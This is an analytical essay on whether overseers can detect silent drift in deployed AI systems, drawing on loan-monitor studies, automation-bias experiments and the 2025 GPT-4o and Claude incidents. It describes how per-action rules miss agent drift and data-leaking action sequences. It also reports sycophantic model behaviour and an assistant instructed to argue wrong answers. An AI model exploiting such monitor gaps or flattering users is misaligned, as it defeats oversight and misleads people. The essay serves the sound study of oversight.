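This result could have been predicted without data from 1.37 million loans. Only the outcomes differed, and the monitors didn't use them, so the result had to be exactly zero. Solozobov presents it as a check that the software worked as intended. It illustrates the blind spot well, but it is no evidence of how often real drift changes only the outcomes.

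The unaltered loans suggest that drift often comes with visible changes. The default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017, and the borrowers also changed. A standard index of how far the scores had moved since 2008 rose from 0.014 in 2009 to 0.759 in 2018, passing Solozobov's alarm threshold of 0.25. All four monitors signaled an alarm from 2012 onward.

The alarms would have been the same if a quarter of the outcomes had been flipped. A lender could tell from the alarms that its borrowers no longer resembled those of 2008, but not whether the model's predictions about them were still right.

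### Rules for single actions

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, proves a related result about AI agents, which carry out tasks through sequences of actions such as reading files and sending messages. Companies usually restrict agents with rules about single actions, such as a list of forbidden tools. But they may have approved an overall pattern of behavior, such as mostly reading data and only occasionally changing it.

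Let τ be the full sequence of an agent's actions, and R the set of sequences that count as approved behavior. Let g(τ) be 1 if some action in the sequence breaks a rule, and 0 otherwise. Fernandez assumes that the rules examine actions individually and never consult R. The theorem is that no function of g(τ) can tell whether τ is in R. The proof is short:

1. Some sequence within the approved range breaks no rule, so g is 0.
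2. Some sequence outside the approved range also breaks no rule, so g is 0 again.
3. Any function of g must give the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one of them.

The theorem depends almost entirely on there being an out-of-range sequence that breaks no rule. Fernandez argues that one exists by taking an out-of-range sequence and replacing its forbidden actions with permitted ones. This works if the problem was an overall pattern, such as too few safe actions, that remains after the replacement, but it doesn't work in general. If a company approved every sequence that breaks no rule, then passing the rules would show that the agent was within its range. The theorem therefore has to assume that the approved range includes some limit that the rules leave out, and given that assumption, it is hardly surprising that the rules can't enforce the limit.

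Fernandez accepts that the theorem might not apply to a check that did consult the approved range, and proposes one. It records how often the agent uses each tool during its first 50 steps, as a kind of baseline sample, and compares later behavior with that record. In one 300-step simulation, the share of safe actions fell from 72% in the first 50 steps to 26% in the last 50, while the share of moderately risky ones rose from 20% to 70%. The comparison raised an alarm at step 256, about 200 steps after the drift began. The rules never raised one, but that isn't evidence for the theorem, because none of the agent's six tools was on the forbidden list.

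The limit here is less severe than in the loan study, where no analysis of the borrowers and their scores could have revealed the flipped outcomes. Counting the agent's actions, by contrast, would have revealed its drift. The rules did not detect the drift because they reduced each action to a pass or a fail.

Fernandez says that every practical enforcement system he knows of works this way. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) likewise describes the defenses shipped with agents as mostly rules for single calls or prompts, but it also covers monitors that check whole sequences, for example by requiring approval before any irreversible action. Such a monitor could handle a case from *SafetyDrift* (2026), in which an agent reads an internal document containing passwords and then sends an email. Each action is acceptable alone, but together they leak data. A limit on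 proportions, such as a minimum share of safe actions, also requires counting. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that plain rules about the order of events can't express a rate over a period.

The nurse is in a similar position to the rules if she judges flags one at a time, because every flag on a ward could be plausible even when there are far too many of them.

### Drift that shows in the output

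Large changes in output rates can be obvious. If the tool began flagging 300 patients in 1,000, the ward would run out of doctors to send. It would take experiments to find out how large a change must be for people to notice it reliably.

Text produced by a system can also contradict itself. Suppose a nurse reads a summary of a patient's notes that lists no known allergies, then advises against penicillin because of an allergy. She can tell without opening the notes that one of those statements is wrong. She can also reject impossible claims, such as a discharge date before the admission date or a heart rate of 900, using only general knowledge.

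Errors of this kind are evidence of drift only if they become more frequent when the system drifts, since the approved system may have made some too. Suppose one in 1,000 summaries from the approved system contradicts itself, compared with one in 50 from a drifted system. A single contradiction then multiplies the odds of drift by 20. If the nurse put the chance of drift at 1% before seeing the contradiction, she should now put it at about 17%, which is a good reason to call the vendor but not to conclude that the system has changed. A run of 100 summaries without a contradiction would divide the odds by about seven.

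She can do this calculation only if she knows roughly how often the approved system contradicted itself. Consistency is also a weak guide to accuracy, because an update could stop a model from contradicting itself by making it repeat the same false statement.

### Checking the answers instead of the system

An overseer can also check whether the outputs are true without knowing which system produced them. This is easy for some answers, such as a short proof. A lawyer can look up a case that an AI system cites, and a programmer can run the code it wrote.

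Since no single patient's outcome can show that a risk estimate was wrong, the hospital has to follow up a number of flagged patients. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number needed to detect a change from p₀ to p₁:

N ≥ [(z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is 18/67, the approved tool's hit rate, and p₁ is 9/67, the rate after the silent change. If the hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (z₁ = 1.645) and wants an 80% chance of catching the change (z₂ = 0.842), it needs about 57 flagged patients. With the approved tool, it would expect about 15 of them to deteriorate, and it would raise the alarm if nine or fewer did. The formula is approximate, and a correction that NIST also gives raises the number of patients needed to about 65.

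Smaller drops take much longer to find:

| Drop in hit rate | Flagged patients to follow up | Patients on the ward in that time |
|---|---|---|
| From 27% to 13% | 57 | 850 |
| From 27% to 20% | 241 | 3,600 |
| From 27% to 24% | 1,440 | 21,500 |

The hospital could also check unflagged patients, because the silent change harms them most. It raises the share of them who deteriorate from 2 in 933 to 11 in 933. With the same error rates, the hospital would need to follow up about 370 unflagged patients and raise an alarm if three or more deteriorated. That is more follow-up work than checking 57 flagged patients, but far more patients are unflagged, so the hospital would reach a decision after about 400 patients in total instead of 850.

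Comparisons with outcomes have exposed weaknesses in widely used tools. Hundreds of US hospitals ran the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that when researchers compared the model's alerts with outcomes at a large academic center, it had missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations, a pattern that no individual alert would have revealed.

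Such a test doesn't identify the system. A lower hit rate could come from a change in the tool or in the patients, and even if the rate is still 27%, the vendor may have replaced the tool with an equally good one. This often doesn't matter for interpreting flags, because a nurse who learns that 13% of recent flags were right can use that figure whatever the cause. The cause matters more to the safety committee, which has to decide whether to call the vendor or retrain the staff. The figure also describes only flags that the hospital has already followed up, so it could be out of date the next day if the vendor changes the tool.

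Organizations with too many outputs for people to check may have another AI model grade them, but the grader can drift too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the grader re-score a fixed set of cases clinicians have already labeled, to see whether its behavior has changed. Fixed cases can't show whether the grader is still reliable on the current mix of patients, so clinicians also need to review new cases.

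### Late outcomes and rare errors

The hospital tool predicts deterioration within 24 hours, so the hospital soon learns whether a flag was right. Banks typically wait 30 to 180 days to learn whether a transaction was fraudulent, according to Solozobov, and a provider could update a model several times in that period.

Partial outcomes can shorten the wait. Sanderink studied a model that ranks up to 100 US stocks by their expected returns over the next 20 trading days. A monitor that compared the rankings with returns before the 20 days were up gave warning a median of 25 trading days sooner than a measure that used only completed periods. This was a simulation on historical data for one group of stocks, but the approach seems sensible wherever early signs of the outcome exist. A lender, for instance, could count missed first payments instead of waiting for defaults.

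Detecting rare errors takes many checks. If 1% of a system's answers are wrong, the chance that 300 randomly chosen answers are all correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 checks without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* recommends this rule of thumb to quality managers. The number of checks needed is inversely proportional to the error rate, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 checks.

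Random checks are therefore a poor way to find a fault like the one that makes the tool treat a 100-year-old as a newborn. An engineer could find that fault by testing a single made-up patient, but only if they already suspected it.

### Outcomes that the flags change

A flag is meant to get a doctor to the bedside in time to prevent the deterioration it predicts. If the doctor succeeds, the flag looks like a false alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a tool that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure stays stable, and the tool seems to have overestimated the risk.

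A tool appears worse the more harm it prevents. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect with a tool whose true accuracy stayed constant. When the tool raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured hit rate was off by about 65% of the true value.

This undermines the test on 57 flagged patients. Suppose the trial that established the 27% figure was a silent trial, which *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes as running a tool without showing its predictions to the people who will use it. Nobody acted on the flags, so 18 of the 67 flagged patients deteriorated. Once the tool is in use, doctors might prevent half of those cases:

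| | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Unflagged patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tool in a silent trial | 18 of 67 | 2 of 933 |
| Approved tool in use, doctors prevent half the cases | 9 of 67 | 2 of 933 |
| After the silent change, doctors prevent none | 9 of 67 | 11 of 933 |

From flagged patients alone, the hospital couldn't tell whether the tool was saving lives or had stopped working properly. The results for unflagged patients show the difference. Ansari and colleagues prove that acting on flags doesn't distort those results, as long as the tool affects care only through its flags. That condition may fail on a real ward, because nurses busy with flagged patients could have less time for the others.

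The most direct remedy is to withhold the flags for some randomly chosen patients and see how many deteriorate. But once a ward relies on a tool, this could put those patients at risk. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many cases the treatment prevented and use that to correct the hit rate. In their simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones. The method requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect. That estimate assumes that the hospital has recorded everything that influences both who gets treated and who deteriorates, and no one can test that assumption from the data.

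A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how a high predicted risk of death can lead clinicians to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines when a tool can harm patients in this way while its measured performance stays good. If such a tool drifted and began giving high risks to patients who could have survived, and they died after clinicians withdrew treatment, its predictions would count as correct.

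## Whether people notice that a system has drifted

Under premise 4, an overseer without an independent reference has only the outputs and an impression of them. This describes someone who knows nothing about the subject and doesn't remember earlier outputs. But the nurse has worked on wards for years and has seen months of flags. She might find a flagged patient sitting up and eating lunch and conclude that the flag is wrong, or she might feel that the tool has been flagging patients too readily lately. She needs no records or statistics for either judgment.

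### What expertise and memory add

Her expertise lets her judge a patient without the tool. If she has examined the patient, her judgment is an independent, though fallible, reference because it rests on evidence other than the output. She loses this reference when she hasn't seen the patient, or when the risk shows only in a combination of laboratory results that nobody could read at a glance.

A person's judgment can expose drift even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose the nurse and the tool each give a yes-or-no verdict on every patient. She misjudges 10% of patients, the approved tool misjudges 1%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 10.8% of patients, and she will be wrong in 11 out of 12 of those cases, so she should defer to the tool. Then a silent update makes the tool misjudge 20% of patients. She and the tool now disagree on 26% of patients, and the tool is wrong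 in 69% of those cases. If she keeps deferring, she will make twice as many errors as she would on her own.

She can't tell from any single disagreement whether the tool has changed, but disagreements become more than twice as common, and she could notice that. To do so, she has to make up her mind before looking at the tool's verdict and keep a rough count of disagreements.

Her memory of past flags helps her less. It is an impression of the tool's outputs, so it isn't strictly an independent reference, but it works like an unwritten baseline sample because today's flags can conflict with it. Suppose she oversees 30 patients a shift and sees about two flags. If an update raises the flag rate from 67 to 80 per 1,000, the share of shifts with four or more flags rises from 14% to 22%. Few people would notice that difference, and after a few months she would remember the new rate instead. A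 nurse who joined the ward after the update would have no memory of the approved tool.

So premise 4, as it stands, is false of most overseers. This helps them only if people use their expertise and memory well enough to notice drift, which experiments can test.

### An assistant that was always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how people respond to an AI assistant's track record. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and people got about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

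The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it was always right, always wrong or, in some of the experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the main measure was how often participants came to agree with it.

In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates learned the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 in the second never learned it. The fifth question in both was one the participant had felt unsure about. The third experiment, with 420 undergraduates, assigned feedback at random. Its fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), which made the assistant's task harder because it had to talk people out of a right answer they firmly believed. About half of these participants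 had conversations, and the rest saw only a one-line hint.

The table shows how many of those who had conversations adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

| How sure they were at first | Feedback? | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
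| Sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. With feedback, people trusted the bad assistant less, but 61% of those who were unsure still followed it after seeing it fail four times in a row.

People without feedback did notice something. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, the truthful assistant persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while the untruthful one persuaded only 53%. Participants also rated the untruthful assistant as saying incorrect things somewhat more often. Yet by the fifth conversation they trusted it as much as others trusted the truthful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people felt confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. The nurse would likewise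 have to go from thinking that a flag is wrong to concluding that the tool is unreliable.

Students who rated themselves more expert in a subject answered its questions more accurately, but they were no harder to persuade. Those who enjoy effortful thinking resisted persuasion slightly better. Because the students rated their own expertise, and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", this is weak evidence about nurses or radiologists.

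An assistant instructed to persuade is also a poor model of a risk score. The one-line hints, which only named an answer, are closer to a flag. They persuaded far fewer people than conversations did (17% compared with 42%), but the pattern was the same. With feedback, 25% of people followed a hint from a source that had been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The students had no money at stake and only five encounters, so a nurse would have more reason and more opportunity to learn. But a tool that is wrong every time should be much easier to catch than one that has slipped from 27% to 13%.

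### What feedback makes possible

Participants in Li and Steyvers's study did learn to correct for a miscalibrated AI, but they received immediate feedback after each of their 50 judgments. Their success therefore doesn't conflict with the failures in the experiments without feedback.

Li and Steyvers also built a model of how the learning works. Let v be the participant's estimate, on a given trial, of the probability that the AI is right, and let g be 1 if it turns out to be right and 0 if it doesn't. The participant's baseline trust b then changes by

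b(new) = b(old) + α × (g − v)

where α is a learning rate. A similar rule adjusts how much weight the participant gives to the AI's stated confidence. The model's predictions matched people's decisions on 75% of trials.

Every adjustment in this model is proportional to the surprise, g − v. Someone who never learns g has no surprise, so their trust stays where it started. This follows from the model's setup and isn't a finding, but it fits the second experiment, where students without feedback showed no systematic change in their reliance on the assistant over the first four conversations.

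Even immediate feedback doesn't always teach people how to interpret an AI's confidence. In one group, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Those participants' accuracy rose from 42% in the first ten trials to 69% in the last ten, but 44% of them did not exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. People apparently find it easier to learn that a system overstates its confidence than that its signals have reversed.

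The nurse could in principle get the feedback she needs, because each flag is about the next 24 hours. But she would need about 25 shifts to see 50 flags, and she would have to find out what happened to patients after she went home. Successful treatment would also make some correct flags look like false alarms. Feedback on a ward is slower and more ambiguous than in either experiment, so she would probably learn more slowly than the participants did, if she learned at all.

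### Automation bias and a long run of good performance

Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine, is much older than AI and is well documented in aviation. It is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, even though it arises in the deployer's workplace, where the provider has little control over staffing or time pressure. They add that an overseer's automation bias would be hard to prove, because in many decisions nobody knows the right answer. A court would then lack the same reference that the overseer lacked.

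A long run of good performance makes the bias worse. In a 1993 experiment by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges. They missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it alternated between higher and lower. People who only had to watch the gauges caught the failures well, so the problem came from dividing their attention, as a nurse on a busy ward does all day.

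Some of this behavior is reasonable. Checking takes time, and after hundreds of checks that find nothing, that time seems better spent on patients. Deferring to the tool is also right while the tool is much better than the overseer, as in the example of the yes-or-no verdicts. But this means she is checking least when the tool changes, and she will tend to attribute the first few disagreements to her own mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, so deference may be greatest where errors are hardest to find.

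In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, some participants used an assistant that had been right four times. Of those who received feedback, and so knew its record, 67% then gave up a correct answer when it gave wrong advice, compared with 38% of those who received no feedback. The researchers didn't test this difference, but each group had at least 39 people, so it is unlikely to be chance. Feedback made people better at distrusting a bad assistant but worse at catching a good one's first error. A nurse who followed up outcomes before an update would therefore trust the system more, and she would have to follow them up afterwards to correct that trust.

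People don't always need a track record to trust a system, though. In the fourth experiment, 83% of the people who disagreed with GPT-5 came around to its view in their first conversation with it, compared with 50% for human advisers.

### Clinicians who received wrong advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how biased AI predictions affect clinicians' diagnoses. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three causes was. Every clinician saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a normal model and some with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. From a baseline of 73%, the normal model raised accuracy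 by 2.9 percentage points and the biased model lowered it by 11.3.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves. As the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the design, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists did far worse on the mammograms with wrong suggestions:

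| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI did. They could see the mammogram throughout, so an overseer can have an independent reference and still not use it.

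Another study found no such benefit from experience. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive care doctors AI suggestions for drug and fluid doses. The doctors' years of practice had almost no relation to how closely they followed the suggestions. However, the suggestions weren't deliberately wrong, and nobody knows the ideal dose for such patients. Experience may help people reject bad advice without making them follow advice less in general.

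Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may be because good recommendations raised the second group's score.

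The study closest to the hospital tool is *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), which tested AI that helps nurses recognize imminent emergencies. According to AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses performed 50% to 60% better with more accurate predictions, and much worse when the prediction was wrong. Because so few participants were licensed nurses, the results mostly concern beginners. Morey told Ohio State University that since no algorithm is perfect, people and AI together have "to be able to cope with a poor-performing AI algorithm".

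### Where people look when the AI is wrong

Two studies tracked clinicians' eyes and got opposite results. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put 19 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient. The physicians examined the patient and chose doses before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change them. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in scenarios with an unsafe recommendation and 704 times in those with a safe one, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong.

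By contrast, radiologists in a mammography study looked at cancers less often and for less time when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The share of cancers they detected fell from 71% to 39%.

The difference probably lies in the kind of error. A physician who has just chosen a dose can see that a dangerous one on the screen is far from their own. When the system misses a cancer, the reader has no mark to check and less reason to look closely at that area. The silent change to the hospital tool does most of its harm in the same way, because the nurse has least reason to visit the patients it doesn't flag.

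### Explanations as a safeguard

If an AI displays its reasons, an overseer might notice that they are bad even when the conclusion looks normal. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by showing half of the clinicians the biased model's predictions with an image that highlighted what the model had relied on. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the highlighting made it plain that the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 percentage points with explanations, compared with 11.3 without them, and that difference could be due to chance.

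The results of the intensive care studies are similar. In the larger one, doctors changed their fluid doses by an average of 90 milliliters an hour after an AI suggestion without an explanation and 85 after one with an explanation. Doctors who said the explanations were more useful followed the advice no more or less closely than the others. In the eye-tracking study, physicians paid more attention to the recommendation during unsafe scenarios, but not to the explanations, although 19 physicians were too few to rule out a modest effect.

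A language model can display its reasoning, which gives readers more to object to. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians attempted a diagnosis, tried again after seeing the model's answer, and tried a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts were often no better than their first or even worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't help, though the estimates are very imprecise. The physicians tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or poor. Like the students who rated the untruthful assistant as less accurate, they had some sense of a problem, but it didn't improve their decisions.

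Explanations don't seem to help users much even when the system is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which AI raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, which wasn't a significant improvement. These experiments give little reason to expect that an overseer who reads a system's explanations will notice that the system has changed.

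Information from outside the system looks more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 with deliberate errors in half of the cases. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light that showed the average accuracy rating three models from other developers gave the recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial tested the two cues only together, so their separate effects are unknown. This matters for drift because a benchmark score describes the model that someone tested and would stay on the screen after a silent update, whereas the traffic light depends on the recommendation in front of the physician.

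### Experiments in which the accuracy changes

Most of these experiments test whether people catch wrong outputs from a system whose reliability is fixed. Noticing drift is a different task, because the person has learned to trust the system for good reason and then has to unlearn that trust without being told the system has changed. Few experiments change a system's accuracy partway through without telling the participants.

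The mammography study comes closest to testing this with professionals, since the suggestions were always right for the first ten cases and then wrong 30% of the time. But it compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not early wrong ones with late ones, so the published figures don't show whether the radiologists grew suspicious. It also had no comparison group that skipped the first ten cases, so the effect of those cases is unknown. In Jones and colleagues' study, the truthful assistant became untruthful only on the last question, so participants had no time to adapt. In the 1993 experiment, the automation changed repeatedly, which seems to have kept people alert, whereas a hospital tool might change once a year.

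None of these studies followed professionals for months while a tool they relied on slowly got worse, so we still don't know how long a nurse would take to notice. The best evidence comes from changes to systems in public use.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Over the weekend, users posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and applauding reckless decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April.

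This was quick, but the users had advantages that the nurse lacks. OpenAI had announced the update, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that it improved the model's personality, so they knew to look for a change. Many of them used ChatGPT daily and could compare it with their memory of the week before. Some of the answers were also bad enough to recognize without comparison. The fast public reaction could have happened even if almost every individual user noticed nothing, because ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users. If only one in 100,000 had noticed and complained, that would have been 5,000 complaints.

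People may also have reacted more slowly than it seemed. Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates for the flattery, which suggests that it had begun to build up before the version people protested.

OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. In its account a week later, the company said that its standard evaluations looked good and that users who tried the new version in a comparison test seemed to like it. It had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the comparison test and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

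The testers' impression was a better guide than the measurements. They knew the earlier versions well and were judging the model's general manner, which no test had measured. The comparison test failed because people who rate answers one at a time may prefer a flattering one, while the harm lies in a pattern over many conversations. The same problem applies to plausible outputs generally.

### Claude in August and September 2025

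Anthropic had a much less clear-cut case a few months later. Its postmortem of 17 September 2025 described three infrastructure faults that had intermittently made its Claude models' answers worse. The weights hadn't changed, so the drift came entirely from the serving software and hardware.

The earliest fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a version that handled longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change on 29 August to how traffic was spread across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Two more faults appeared on 25 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

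Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish those reports from the usual level of complaints. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. It fixed the routing on 4 September, a month after the fault began, and extended the fix to most of its platforms by the middle of September. Even the fault that produced foreign characters, which any reader could recognize as an error, lasted eight days.

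The faults were hard to recognize because they affected users unevenly. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have later requests go there too. Some people therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports could conflict even when both were accurate. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Users couldn't see which server had answered, and they could compare an answer only with their memory of earlier ones.

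Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline users were reporting. The company said one reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final result can miss them. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations people were complaining about. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic later said it would run more sensitive evaluations, and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

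### Complaints as evidence

In both cases users were right and the company's tests were wrong, but this doesn't show that complaints are a reliable sign of drift. These cases are famous because the complaints turned out to be true. People often complain that AI models have got worse, and most of those complaints never lead to a published investigation.

In a more typical case, many users said in late 2023 that GPT-4 had become lazy and was leaving tasks unfinished. OpenAI replied in December that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November. Either people were reacting some weeks late to the November version, or they had mistaken an old fault for a new one. The fault was probably real, since OpenAI released a version in January that was meant to reduce it. An OpenAI executive had suggested earlier in 2023 that heavy use can also cause false alarms, because people start to notice problems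 that were there from the beginning.

A surge in complaints can be informative even if most surges are false alarms. Suppose a system gets worse in one week out of 20, and complaints surge in 80% of those weeks and in 10% of the others. Then the system has got worse in about 30% of the weeks with a surge. That is about six times the overall rate of 5%, so a surge justifies running tests, but a company that withdrew an update after every surge would usually be withdrawing one that hadn't made the system worse.

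Silence is harder to interpret. On the same figures, a week without a surge lowers the chance that the system has got worse from 5% to about 1%, but only if there are enough users that someone is likely to notice. A hospital may have only 40 busy nurses using its tool, so their silence is weak evidence that the tool hasn't got worse. A complaint from one experienced nurse could be stronger evidence than months of silence from the rest, especially if she judged her patients before seeing the tool's output.

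## Whether an overseer can know the system is unchanged without checking

Suppose nobody on the ward has complained, the nurse has noticed nothing odd, and the tool is still as the committee approved it. She takes a flag to indicate a 27% risk, and she is right. On the weak conclusion she still doesn't know this, because she would believe the same thing if the vendor had changed the tool last week. This assumes that a person who can't tell two situations apart doesn't know which one she is in. That assumption is stricter than it sounds. A driver who finds her car where she parked it couldn't tell if a prankster had swapped it for an identical one, but most people would say she knows the car is hers.

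### The stopped clock

In 1948 Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time, a case that OpenStax's *Knowledge* retells. If the clock shows two o'clock, the man's belief that it is two o'clock is true, and he has a decent reason for it, since clocks are usually right. Yet few people would say that he knows the time, because he would have believed it was two o'clock whenever he looked. The same textbook includes an example from the Indian philosopher Dharmakīrti, in which a traveler sees a mirage of water in a valley that happens to have real water just below the ground.

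The nurse could be right in the same way. Suppose the vendor makes the silent change, so that the tool catches only 45% of the patients who will deteriorate and wrongly flags about 6% of the rest. In the same month the ward starts taking sicker patients, and 46 in 1,000 deteriorate instead of 20. The tool now flags about 77 patients, of whom about 21 deteriorate, which is 27% again. Her reading of a flag is correct, but only because two changes happened to cancel out. (Her reading of an unflagged patient is badly wrong, since about 25 of them now deteriorate.)

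A reader who is mistaken about what an output means can also become right by luck. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) imagines that Sam has always confused the twins Judy and Trudy. One day Sam hits his head and, without realizing it, starts taking a woman for Judy only if she has a mole over her left eye. Judy happens to develop such a mole that same day. Sam will now identify her correctly, but Goldman doubts that he knows who she is. A nurse who misremembered her training and always thought a flag indicated a 13% risk would be in the same position once the silent change made her right.

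So a reading can be correct without the reader knowing that it is. But these examples don't prove the weak conclusion, because in all of them something has gone wrong and the reading is correct only by luck. When the tool hasn't drifted, nothing has gone wrong, and the nurse is more like someone who reads the time from a running clock. People normally count that as knowing the time, even if nobody has checked the clock.

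### The reliabilist reply

Reliabilism is the view that a true belief can be knowledge because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer has never considered whether the process is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* mentions an early version by Frank Ramsey in 1931 and David Armstrong's comparison of a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Alvin Goldman observes that people even say an automatic door "knows" someone is coming. The door has no reasons or evidence, but it can tell whether someone is there, and Goldman thinks the concept of knowledge grew out of this kind of ability.

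In Dretske's version, knowledge is belief caused by information. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times more. You know your friend is at the door if that pattern makes you believe it, but not if any knock would have convinced you. Jaeger (2004) explains that, on Dretske's view, you can see that there is beer in the fridge without having any information about whether your eyesight is reliable.

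By this standard, a nurse whose tool hasn't drifted may know what a flag indicates. She learned in training to associate a flag with a certain risk, flagged patients still run that risk, and the flag causes her belief. She would know only the risk, not what will happen to the patient. Dretske insists that nobody can know in advance that their ticket will lose a fair lottery, however many tickets there are, and 27% is much further from certainty than a ticket's chance of losing a large lottery.

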